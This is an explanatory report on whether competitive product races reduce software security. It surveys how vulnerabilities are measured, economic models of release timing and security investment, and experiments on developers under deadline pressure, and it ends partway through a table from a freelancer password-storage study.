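# Do competitive product races make software less secure? The historical evidence

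## The claim and the ways to measure it

Software companies often compete in product races, in which firms gain by releasing a product or feature before their rivals. A firm that is first with a new browser, phone or internet-connected camera can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and a firm that adds a popular feature late can lose customers. Many people believe that these races make software less secure. They argue that engineers in a hurry skip tests, reviews and protections that buyers cannot see, and that attackers later find the resulting mistakes.

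### Three claims in one

People who believe that competitive races make software less secure usually treat three claims as one. The first is that competition makes firms release software earlier than they otherwise would. The second is that earlier release leads to more vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. The third and broadest is that competition lowers security over a product's whole life, from the first sale until the last customer stops using it.

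Any of these can be true while the others are false. A firm can meet an early release date by leaving out features instead of tests, which gives attackers less code to search. Or it can ship a flawed first version because a rival is close behind, then repair it quickly because unhappy customers can switch. Competition would then bring release forward and add vulnerabilities at launch, yet security over ten years might still be better than under a monopolist with no reason to hurry the repairs. Competition can also harm security without causing haste. Makers of cheap cameras who compete only on price may take their time over the design and then spend nothing on updates.

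So it matters which claim a piece of evidence tests. An experiment in which programmers work under time pressure tests the effect of haste, which could come from a rival but could equally come from the Christmas season or an impatient manager. Statistical comparisons of markets with few and many sellers measure competition, but they usually lack data on whether anyone hurried.

### The life of a vulnerability

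The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme keeps a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, called a CVE, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reproduces the programme's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. This means an attacker can read data, alter it or put the system out of action.

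*Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, by Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, divides the life of a vulnerability into six events: creation, discovery, the appearance of an exploit (a program or set of commands that takes advantage of the flaw), public disclosure, the release of a patch, and its installation. Their order varies.

These events can be years apart, as they were for Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. According to MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022), the library's developers created the conditions for the flaw in July 2013, when they added a user-requested feature that let Log4j look up outside resources while writing a log entry. An attacker who got a specially written line into the log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.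 A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem more than eight years later, in late November 2021, to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j, according to CBS News. Public disclosure and the first patch came in December. Installation has no single date because many other products contain copies of Log4j, and a US government review board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

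Vulnerabilities arise even without a product race, so the question is whether races add more. The Log4j vulnerability, for example, came from a feature that a user requested and the Apache Software Foundation added to software it gives away.

Frei and colleagues point out that the gaps between the events carry different risks. Between discovery and disclosure, only a small group knows of the flaw, and outsiders cannot tell whether that group consists of criminals or of researchers helping the vendor. Between disclosure and patch, the flaw is public and the vendor has supplied no remedy, although users can sometimes protect themselves with a workaround. Once a patch exists, the remaining delay depends mostly on whoever runs the software.

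Vendors often try to close the middle gap by publishing the patch and the disclosure together. This works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. It found that attackers who watch the public code can often spot a fix weeks or months before the project discloses the flaw and distributes the patch.

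### Counting vulnerabilities

Counting CVEs is the easiest way to compare the security of two products. Each CVE records a flaw that somebody found and published, so the count depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws the product had.

Christey and Martin maintained two vulnerability databases and had tired of seeing their data misused. Their paper, *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), describes four biases in such data. Selection bias comes from researchers' choices about which software to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for. Publication bias comes from what researchers and databases then decide to publish. Abstraction bias, which they consider the most common source of trouble, arises when one database gives a single identifier to ten related flaws and another gives ten. Measurement bias covers mistakes in verifying a flaw or rating its severity; a vague report, for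 example, frequently gets the worst possible score. These biases can have large effects. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding a single type of flaw produced a visible spike in ten years of data for that type. Another, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping new findings private to benefit a new business, which lowers the count without making anyone safer.

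Recent totals have the same weakness on a bigger scale. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 3,009 new CVEs for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026, nearly six times as many. Software did not become six times worse in that year, and AI-assisted bug finding has probably contributed to the increase. An earlier rise came from a change in who could assign CVEs. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to assign its own, and it began issuing them for thousands of bug fixes that developers had copied into older versions. Counts also often dip because people are on holiday or ill, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The size of a trend depends on who is counting, too. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, about twice as many, as Greig reported in *Google: Vulnerability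 disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for the same two months are 4,275 and 12,252, nearly a threefold increase.

Popularity is the most awkward bias for a study of competition. Frei and colleagues found that ten vendors out of 2,491 accounted for 20% of the vulnerabilities published in 2007, and Microsoft headed the list in every year from 2000 to 2007. The vendors at the top also made most of the software in daily use. Attackers and researchers have good reason to search such products first, so a dominant firm tends to collect more CVEs than a small one even if its code is no worse. Anyone comparing the raw counts might therefore blame a lack of competition for a difference caused by this extra attention.

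Measuring vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code corrects for the fact that large programs have more room for error, but it creates other distortions. The data that Li and Paxson collected include a 103-line website add-on with one known vulnerability and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with 917 in about 20 million lines. That is 9.7 per thousand lines for the add-on and 0.05 for Linux, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. Yet the add-on's rate is based on a single discovery, and a flaw in Linux can endanger vastly more people. A vendor could also lower its rate by adding harmless code. And because the rate still counts only the vulnerabilities people have found, it has every bias of the raw count.

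### Patch time

Patch time is the number of days between a vendor learning of a vulnerability and releasing a fix. It is an appealing measure here because it tracks something the vendor does. Two statistical studies of competition use it, and their results point in different directions. But outsiders seldom know when a vendor first learned of a flaw, so researchers count from whatever event they can observe.

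Estimates of how long developers take to fix security flaws vary widely. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study that found an average of 11 days for JavaScript packages and another in which developers of Python packages fixed about 41% of flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives a median of 34 days to create a patch. *Chasing the Clock* (2025), which covers Maven, a large collection of Java libraries, reports an average of more than 1,500 days for flaws of moderate and high severity. Differences in developers' speed are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because a few very old flaws raise an average but barely change a median, and much of the rest probably comes from how each team defined the start and end of the fix time.

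The disclosure date of a flaw is a poor substitute for the date it was reported. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes cases in which the fixed version came out before the listed disclosure date, which would make the patch time negative. Li and Paxson found that flaws entered the National Vulnerability Database a median of 27 days after the earliest public mention they could find. One flaw, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, appeared on a public mailing list in July 2013 and entered the database in October 2016.

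Patch time also leaves out the years before anyone reports a flaw. In half of the projects that Li and Paxson studied, the median vulnerability had been in the code for more than 438 days before its repair, and a third of all the vulnerabilities had been there for over three years. These are cautious estimates, because the researchers dated each flaw from the latest change to the lines that the fix touched. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, lasted a median of 781 days, compared with 230 for SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a form on a website. Flaws in operating systems and flaws in web software could therefore have very different lifespans for reasons unrelated to competition.

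Patch time also does not measure the quality of the fix. About 7% of the fixes in the same data did not completely close the security hole, and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way. A firm that rushes repairs under competitive pressure would score well on patch time even if those repairs were faulty.

### Exposure

Exposure is the share of users or devices running software with a known, unfixed vulnerability. It is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about, because a patch protects only those who install it, and many people do not.

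*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It followed over 150,000 medium and large US organisations between 2000 and 2018, all of which ran their websites on the Apache web server, a free program from the same foundation that maintains Log4j. A web server normally sends its software's name and version number along with each page, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of websites, had stored this information for years. The researchers matched the version numbers against published lists of Apache's flaws and fixes. In an average month, 68% of the organisations were running a version with a publicly known severe flaw, according to *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. For 57% a secure version was already available.

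An earlier draft of the study, *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (2023), contains the starker finding that organisations left a severe flaw unpatched for six months in 76% of cases. The draft tracked how affected organisations responded to 15 Apache releases that fixed severe flaws, covering 161,106 cases from 55,558 organisations. Organisations updated within two months in 12% of cases, and between two and six months in another 12%. The 76% is a share of these cases, so it does not mean that 76% of all 150,000 organisations never updated. Six months after a July 2006 release fixed a flaw that let remote attackers crash a server and possibly run their own code on it, 72% of the affected organisations had not updated. By the middle of 2009, more than 30% of organisations were still running vulnerable versions.

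Price cannot explain the delay, because Apache's updates are free. The effort of updating seems to matter more. Organisations that rented their servers from a large cloud provider were 11 to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw for which a fix existed, whereas busy websites, which had more to lose from an attack, were more likely to have one. Organisations also took longer to install updates that contained feature changes. The study did not set out to examine product races, but this last result bears on them directly, because a vendor that bundles security fixes with new features to keep up with a rival may slow the installation of those fixes.

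Version numbers are imperfect evidence of danger. A server's configuration can keep attackers from reaching a flaw, and some Linux distributors patch an old version of Apache without changing its number, so a patched server still looks vulnerable from outside. But studies of other software also found incomplete patching. After Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was disclosed in 2014, patching levelled off after two weeks with 3% of top websites still vulnerable, according to lecture notes from NYU. Patching was worse on personal computers. *The Attack of the Clones* covers ten common programs, including browsers and document readers, and found that for the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch by the time an exploit appeared. Programs that update themselves did better.

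Exposure therefore depends on both the vendor and its customers. A dominant firm that installs its updates automatically could leave fewer people exposed than five competitors whose customers ignore update notices, even if all five write better code.

### Measuring competition

Competition needs a measure too, and most statistical work uses market concentration, meaning how far a few firms hold most of a market. The usual index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. For three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent it is

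50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If a fourth firm entered and took 10 percentage points of market share from the leader, the index would fall to 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

High concentration usually means weak competition, but the index doesn't measure speed. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000 whether they are racing each other or hardly competing. The score also depends on how the researcher defines the market, for example on whether phone and desktop browsers count as one market or two.

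A full test of the belief would have the same firm, with the same engineers and customers, build the same product once with a rival and once without. Equally skilled people would search both versions for flaws, and researchers would record release dates, vulnerabilities, patch times and exposure until both versions went out of use. Nobody can run that experiment. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which a change or split that researchers did not arrange lets them compare similar cases. Examples include a rival's sudden arrival or a firm's switch to a faster release schedule.

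Four kinds of product have histories long enough to search for such changes. In web browsers, Netscape released Navigator in December 1994 and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in August 1995; Firefox arrived in 2004 and Google's Chrome in 2008. Among tools for building web applications, the programming language PHP appeared in 1995, and the frameworks Ruby on Rails and Django, which supply ready-made parts for a website, followed in 2004 and 2005. In connected devices, the Mirai malware took over large numbers of cameras and routers in 2016, and a British law on the security of such products came into force in April 2024. In smartphones, Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, the first Android phone followed in October 2008, and Google started issuing monthly security fixes for Android in August 2015.

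## What economic models predict

Economists have built several models of how rivalry affects software security. Their predictions conflict, mostly because the models differ in their assumptions about how a firm earns its money and whether customers can tell a secure product from an insecure one.

### Why haste can pay

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an economic explanation for insecure software that started from three features of software markets. A program gains value as more people use it, which economists call a network effect, partly because other companies then write applications for it. The first copy may cost millions to produce, and later copies almost nothing. Customers who have stored their work in one product find it difficult or expensive to switch.

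Together these features tend to give one firm nearly the whole market. In theory, a customer base is worth the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor. If ten million users would each lose $50 in time and money by switching, the firm that holds them has an asset worth about $500 million. A rival that spends an extra year on testing may find those users already committed to another product. Anderson therefore thought the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was rational in many such markets.

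The race affects design as well as timing. The owner of an operating system has to win over the developers who write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they often had no effect because most applications ran with administrator privileges or the equivalent. *Security Economics* (Anderson 2012) later attributed the insecurity of Windows to Microsoft's platform races against the Mac and OS/2 rather than to careless engineers.

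This argument is about product races in particular, and it depends on the winner taking most of the market. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) describes a model in which security concerns can let rival platforms coexist instead of one becoming a monopoly. If attackers concentrate on the most popular system, some users have a reason to choose another one. Being first to market is then worth less than Anderson supposed, so vendors have less reason to rush.

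### Hidden quality and harm to outsiders

Anderson also borrowed an argument from the economist George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who sees an even chance of getting either will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

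Software security can work the same way. Suppose protecting a camera against intruders adds $10 to its cost, and every buyer would pay $20 for the protection if they could verify it. They can't, so they buy the cheaper camera, and the careful manufacturer has to drop the protection or lose sales. Anderson and Moore thought many software markets work somewhat like this. But the argument doesn't depend on a race, because a monopolist would also have little reason to pay for protection that buyers can't verify.

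Better information would not remove externalities, which are harms to people other than the buyer and seller. In early 2000, attackers used large numbers of hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian, who observed that a computer user might spend $100 on software to protect their own machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare the problem to air pollution. Competition tends to give buyers what they will pay for, so it cannot be expected to supply protection that benefits strangers.

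Anderson's evidence for the importance of incentives came from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks grew careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security. The comparison supports the point about who bears the loss, but it isn't evidence about competition, because Anderson reports no difference in how hard the countries' banks competed.

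### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the repairs that follow an early release, which Anderson said little about. In the model, a vendor chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. Waiting removes bugs but delays both sales and customers' use of the program.

A patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs. One that costs $500,000 to write works out to $50 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers and 5 cents for a vendor with ten million. A vendor with a large market can therefore repair its product cheaply after release, which makes it profitable to release early with more bugs. A carmaker, by contrast, must pay to replace the faulty part in every car. According to the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), a software monopolist releases a product with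 more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at comparable costs, and then invests more in support.

Both versions also conclude that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason is that patching has a fixed cost. A monopolist normally charges a high price and sells fewer copies than would be socially best. With fewer copies to repair, it gains less from patching, so it fixes more bugs before release. Its customers would rather have the program sooner, even with more bugs.

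The welfare result depends on whose losses are counted. Both versions' abstracts describe a trade-off between earlier use and later repair, and neither mentions harm to outsiders. Leaving out outsiders' losses would matter little for a spreadsheet that sometimes crashes, because the buyer suffers the crash, but it would matter a great deal for a vulnerability that lets criminals attack other people from the buyer's computer. Counting those victims' losses would make the socially best release date later, and if the losses were large enough, even the monopolist would be releasing too early.

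The 2003 version also adds a second firm. The firm whose product customers value more then always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product initially has more bugs than its rival's, but customers can use it sooner, and the firm invests more in patching. The model therefore supports the belief that competition brings release forward, but not the belief that it leaves customers worse off over the product's life.

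An early release can even make the later product more reliable. August and Niculescu (2013) point out that a vendor learns about bugs from its users' machines. They quote Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who said error reports had helped eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP by its second service pack. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) summarises a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues, in which a vendor that keeps testing after release can ship earlier, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime. The benefit is less clear for security, because attackers can study the released program at the same time as the vendor's testers.

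Gal-Or and colleagues model bug bounties, which are payments to outside researchers who report vulnerabilities privately. In their model, a bounty makes it more likely that a friendly researcher finds a severe flaw before a criminal does. This lowers the value of further testing before launch, so the vendor releases earlier. They caution that a real vendor would also need enough staff to check the reports and distribute fixes safely.

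*Patching the Cloud* (2015) compared vendors that run software on their own servers, which customers reach over the internet, with vendors whose customers run the program themselves. Vendors that run the software themselves bear a larger share of the cost of defects, yet they make the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them.

### How the number of rivals matters

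Models of release timing usually cover only one or two firms, but other models include the effect of more firms entering the market. *The potential for underinvestment in internet security* (Garcia and Horowitz, 2007) models internet providers and telecommunications companies, which can lose customers if an attack cuts off their service. A provider that stays online while a rival fails can win the rival's customers, which gives it a commercial reason to invest in protection. But as the number of providers grows, several are more likely to survive the attack and have to share those customers.

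In a 2006 draft, Garcia and Horowitz gave an example with $200 million of revenue at stake and a 95% chance of an attack within five years. An attack has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, which further investment in security would halve. Each provider would pay up to about $12 million for this protection if there were two providers, but only about $6 million if there were four. Part of the drop arises because the model divides the same revenue among more firms, so each firm is smaller.

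The best level of investment for the providers can be far below the best level for everyone else, because online shops and their customers lose much more from an outage than the providers do. By the draft's formula, the two providers in the same example may invest too little once the social value of internet use exceeds 4.5 times the revenue at stake. The model covers only keeping a service running, so it can't show whether firms rush new products out.

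Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied a market closer to the one that people usually have in mind. Browser makers give their product away and earn money from the traffic it sends to search engines. In Jo's model, *n* firms each choose a level of security, and firm *i* earns a profit of

πᵢ = a[bᵢ + (1 − B) × sᵢ/S] − φsᵢ²/2.

Here *a* is the revenue from each user, with the total number of users set to 1, and *sᵢ* is firm *i*'s security. *S* is the total security of all firms. *bᵢ* is the share of all users who are loyal to firm *i* and never switch, and *B* is the total share of loyal users. The expression in square brackets is the firm's market share, which consists of its loyal users plus a share of the remaining users in proportion to its security. The last term is the cost of security, which rises at an increasing rate as *sᵢ* grows, and φ sets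 how expensive security is.

A firm should keep adding security until the extra revenue only just covers the extra cost. That happens when

a(1 − B)(S − sᵢ)/S² = φsᵢ.

The firm's own loyal users have dropped out, because they stay whatever it does. All firms therefore face the same condition and choose the same level, *s\**, so that *S* = *ns\**. Substituting this gives

a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s\*) = φs\*,

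and solving for *s\** gives

s\* = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ].

Setting *a*/φ to 1 produces these levels of security for each firm:

| Number of firms | No loyal users (B = 0) | Half of users loyal (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In this model, security is highest with two firms. A monopolist spends nothing on security because it already has every user and loses nothing when attackers break in. Real monopolists do have to fix breaches and are embarrassed by them, so the prediction of zero spending is exaggerated. With more than two firms, each extra rival reduces the share of users a firm gains by improving its security. If one of two equal firms raises its security by 10%, its share of the non-loyal users goes from 50% to 52.4%. If one of five does the same, its share goes from 20% to 21.6%, a gain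 of 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

In the model, loyal users lower security whenever there is more than one firm. If half of users are loyal, two firms choose a security level of 0.35, which is lower than the level five firms choose when all users are willing to switch. The number of competitors alone can therefore be a misleading guide to security. Jo's regressions on browser patches partly agree with the model. Vendors patched faster in more concentrated markets, but the effect was weaker for very dominant firms.

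The model's most doubtful assumption is that users can judge a browser's security accurately and choose a browser on that basis. If they choose for speed or features, firms will compete on those instead, and the lemons problem returns.

### Customers who pay and customers who see advertisements

*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) compares two rivals that charge for their product with two that give it away and earn money from advertising. In both cases, each firm decides what share of its vulnerabilities to fix, and hackers then decide whether to attack. Hackers in the model prefer firms with many customers. Market prices for exploits suggest that real hackers do too. In 2022, a vulnerability in Firefox was worth about 20% as much as a similar one in the more popular Chrome.

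The number of successful attacks on a firm is *h*(1 − σ)²*n*, where *h* is the hackers' gain per customer, σ is the share of vulnerabilities the firm has fixed and *n* is its market share. The term is squared because fixing vulnerabilities reduces both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Fixing half of the vulnerabilities prevents three quarters of successful attacks. A successful attack costs the firm Δ and each of its customers *L*. A proportion μ of customers are savvy, meaning they can observe security and take it into account. The rest ignore security but suffer the same loss from an attack.

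Firms that charge a price invest too little in security for two reasons. The familiar one is that they do not bear all of their customers' losses. The other is that insecurity protects them from a price war. When hackers target firms with many customers, a savvy customer has some reason to avoid the firm that everyone else is joining, so a price cut attracts fewer people than it normally would, and prices stay high. If a firm improves its security, joining a popular firm becomes less risky and customers respond more strongly to prices. Better security also reduces the damage the firm expects from each extra customer, which makes it more willing to cut its own price. Both firms foresee the price war and hold back on security.

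The socially best share of vulnerabilities to fix, with *k* standing for the cost of security, is

σ\_w = h(L + 2Δ)/[2k + h(L + 2Δ)],

whereas firms competing on price choose

σ\_p = h(4Δ − Lμ)/[6k + h(4Δ − Lμ)].

If *h*, *L*, Δ and *k* all equal 1, the best share to fix is 60%. When no customers are savvy, the firms fix 40%, which leads to 2.25 times as many successful attacks as would be best. When all customers are savvy, the firms fix only 33%, which leads to almost 2.8 times as many. Savvy customers make things worse here because their fear of crowds keeps prices up. This odd result can reverse when better security attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing, although the firms still invest too little.

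The similarity of the two products does not affect σ\_p, because two effects cancel out. Customers of similar products switch more readily for better security, but each customer is worth less because prices are lower. When the products are almost interchangeable, the symmetric outcome no longer holds, and one firm invests more and charges less, yet suffers more breaches because its larger customer base attracts hackers. The number of firms does affect security. A monopolist can choose the socially best level, since it can charge customers for the losses it spares them. Adding a second firm makes security worse, and adding a third improves it somewhat. Security is therefore lowest with two firms in this model, whereas in Jo's it is highest with two.

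Rivals funded by advertising have no price war to fear. Each user brings in a fixed revenue, *R*, and better security takes savvy users from the other firm. Competition then produces more security than a monopoly would, and it can produce too much, in the sense that the firms spend more on taking each other's users than the reduction in harm is worth. With the same numbers as before, and a moderate preference for one product over the other (a value of 1 in the model), firms overinvest if

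μ(R − 0.32) > 1.

If half of the users are savvy, *R* must exceed 2.32. If only a tenth are, it must exceed 10.32, more than ten times each user's loss from a breach. Because the typical user of a free service knows little about security, De Cornière and Taylor expect overinvestment only where products differ little.

The right fine also differs between the two business models. Where firms compete on price, a fine equal to their customers' losses is too small, because firms still fear a price war. In the example above, with half of the customers savvy and no compensation for victims, the right fine is 1.375 per breach, while the customers of a firm with half the market lose a total of 0.5. Where firms earn their revenue from advertising, the fine should never exceed the customers' losses. A fine equal to those losses, paid in full to the victims, produces the best level of security.

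Fines can also backfire. Customers who can take precautions, such as encrypting their files, take fewer if they expect firms to be more careful. In one set of calculations for firms that charge a price, a small fine increased the total damage when most customers were savvy.

De Cornière and Taylor count only the losses of firms and their customers. Security that is excessive by that measure could still be too little if hackers use the customers' machines to attack other people. The firms in their model also never choose a release date, so the model leaves out the race to release. Much of the work on release timing does cover haste, but it leaves out competitors.

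### Predictions for the historical cases

If Arora and colleagues are right, a race for a new market should produce early, flawed releases, and the firm with the better product should then invest heavily in patching. The contest between Netscape and Microsoft in the 1990s is an obvious test case. Early releases without later patching would fit Anderson's account better, especially if the winner had locked in its customers.

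For free browsers, both Jo's model and the advertising case imply that security should be worst when a firm has no serious rival and should improve when one appears. The improvement should be delayed because some users stick with a familiar browser. The arrivals of Firefox and Chrome provide a way to test these predictions.

Web frameworks compete for developers, so Anderson's argument about Windows should apply to them, even though many are free and have no sales to protect. If it does, protections that make developers' work harder would be added late or be switched off by default, while protections that require no effort from developers would spread more easily.

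The models' predictions differ on how better-informed buyers affect security. If security is poor because buyers can't observe it, a trustworthy security label on a paid device should lead manufacturers to make the device more secure. But in the basic version of de Cornière and Taylor's pricing model, firms invest less in security when buyers are better informed.

The models' main prediction is that paid devices should be less secure than free browsers. Makers of cameras and routers compete on price, buyers can hardly judge their security, and much of the harm from a hijacked camera falls on strangers. Each of these conditions should weaken security, so a poor record for devices would not show which one was responsible. Browsers are also easier to update, which could make them more secure under any business model. Phones allow a somewhat closer comparison, because a single Android handset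 combines hardware from a manufacturer that depends on sales with software from Google, which earns much of its money from advertising.

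## Experiments and surveys on developers under deadline

In models of release timing, a program released sooner contains more bugs. Researchers can test this assumption by putting some developers under more time pressure than others, but most who have done so counted ordinary mistakes rather than security flaws.

### What haste does to quality

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done per hour but did lower-quality work. Among the papers that measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically, nine found lower quality under pressure and three found the opposite.

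Two of those three contrary results were far from statistically significant and amount to finding no difference. The third was a simple correlation that did not adjust for other differences between projects. But some of the nine are weak too. In one study of company projects, the p-value for the number of defects was 0.4, which means that a difference at least that large would appear about 40% of the time even if pressure had no effect.

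Studies inside companies have had mixed results on whether pressure increases defects. One study of software teams spread over several sites predicted 47% more defects at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest, but it measured pressure by how many tasks people were doing at once. Another compared projects on expedited and normal schedules and could not show that the hurried ones had more defects. At a telecom company, staff named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects, including 70% of faulty algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. If that pattern is general, it is bad for security, because a vulnerability is often in a function that exists and appears to work.

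The review also cites interviews underlying several simulation models, which suggest that people skip code reviews, tests and documentation when time runs short. In a survey of 226 people, respondents named time pressure most often as an obstacle to code reviews. Colleagues might also notice vulnerabilities during reviews and tests. But company studies mostly measured quality by defects or customer satisfaction, so the review provides much stronger evidence linking haste to bugs than to insecurity.

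### A reward that shrinks by the minute

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) gave 54 software engineering students in Finland the written requirements for a cash machine in one session and for an online shop in another. The students had to find defects in the requirements, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money, and design tests for the future program. Each group worked under time pressure in one session and without it in the other.

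In the pressured session, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a factor that fell by 0.02 a minute, from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85. Work worth 20 points would earn 28 after 25 minutes but only 12 after 65. The students had no fixed time limit, but every minute of delay lowered their scores, which makes this closer to a product race than an ordinary deadline is.

| Average result | Under pressure | No pressure |
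|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Test score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Students under time pressure worked much faster, with no statistically significant change in quality, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop in the number of defects found. Across both conditions, students who spent longer tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that time pressure lowers quality because people spend less time on the work, not because they become worse at it.

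If that is right, a firm in a race could make up the loss by adding people. An earlier experiment on manual testing, which Kuutila and colleagues also cover, supports this. Each hurried tester found fewer defects, but several hurried testers together would find 71% more than unhurried testers for the same total effort. Someone would still have to remove the duplicates.

Experience may also matter. Students who had worked in the industry found slightly more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while students with no industry experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). The difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. The tasks were also short and well defined, and the students knew they would earn points for finding defects, whereas developers are rarely rewarded for avoiding vulnerabilities.

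### Deadlines that nobody can meet

Developers also cut corners on purpose. In *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (2021), Basten, Müller and colleagues tested a model by Robert Austin in which two developers compete for their manager's favour. Each has a probability *p* of getting a deadline too short for good work. A developer in that position can admit the delay or hand in flawed work on time, which the manager can't tell from good work.

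Admitting a delay costs the developer *C* points if the colleague appears to be on time. A shortcut damages the company's reputation, so both developers lose *Q₁* points if one of them takes a shortcut and *Q₂* if both do. Suppose the colleague always admits delays. The colleague is then on time with probability 1 − *p*, and admitting a delay is at least as good as a shortcut when

(1 − p)C ≤ Q₁, or p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C.

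Basten and colleagues set *C* to 4 and *Q₁* to 2, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Austin reached the surprising conclusion that if managers set impossible deadlines often enough, missing one stops being embarrassing and developers stop taking shortcuts. But this requires the two developers to trust each other. With *Q₂* at 3 and *p* at 0.9, a developer who expects the colleague to take shortcuts loses 5.8 points by being honest and 2.9 by taking them too.

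In the first experiment, 48 students made on-screen choices between good work and shortcuts, for money. In the second, 124 students did small programming tasks in HTML, the language of web pages. The last column below is the number of shortcuts divided by the total number of tasks, including those with realistic deadlines, for which the model assumes good work.

| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts per impossible deadline | Shortcuts per task |
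|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| HTML tasks | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| HTML tasks | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| HTML tasks | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| HTML tasks | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues emphasise that shortcuts per impossible deadline became less common as such deadlines became routine, and they suggest that constant pressure might improve quality. But customers receive all of the work, so the share of all tasks with a shortcut matters more to them. In the HTML experiment, that share rose from 26% to 36% among the students under the most pressure, who took shortcuts on a smaller proportion of impossible deadlines but faced twice as many. Neither experiment included a group with only realistic deadlines, and under the model's assumptions such a group would have taken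 no shortcuts. The results give reason to doubt that each increase in pressure does equal harm, but they are weak evidence for setting impossible deadlines.

### Being asked for security

Developers can leave out a protection because they are in a hurry or because nobody asked for it. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration system of a photo-sharing website, posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They offered either 100 or 200 euros, and asked only some of the freelancers to store users' passwords securely.

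A careful website stores the output of a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. It adds a random value called a salt to each password before hashing, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply look up common passwords. The researchers counted a first submission as secure if it used any kind of hashing. They left out one freelancer who had guessed that the job was a study.

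| Group | Secure first submissions |
|---|---|
| Asked for security, €100 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Asked for security, €200 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Not asked, €100 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
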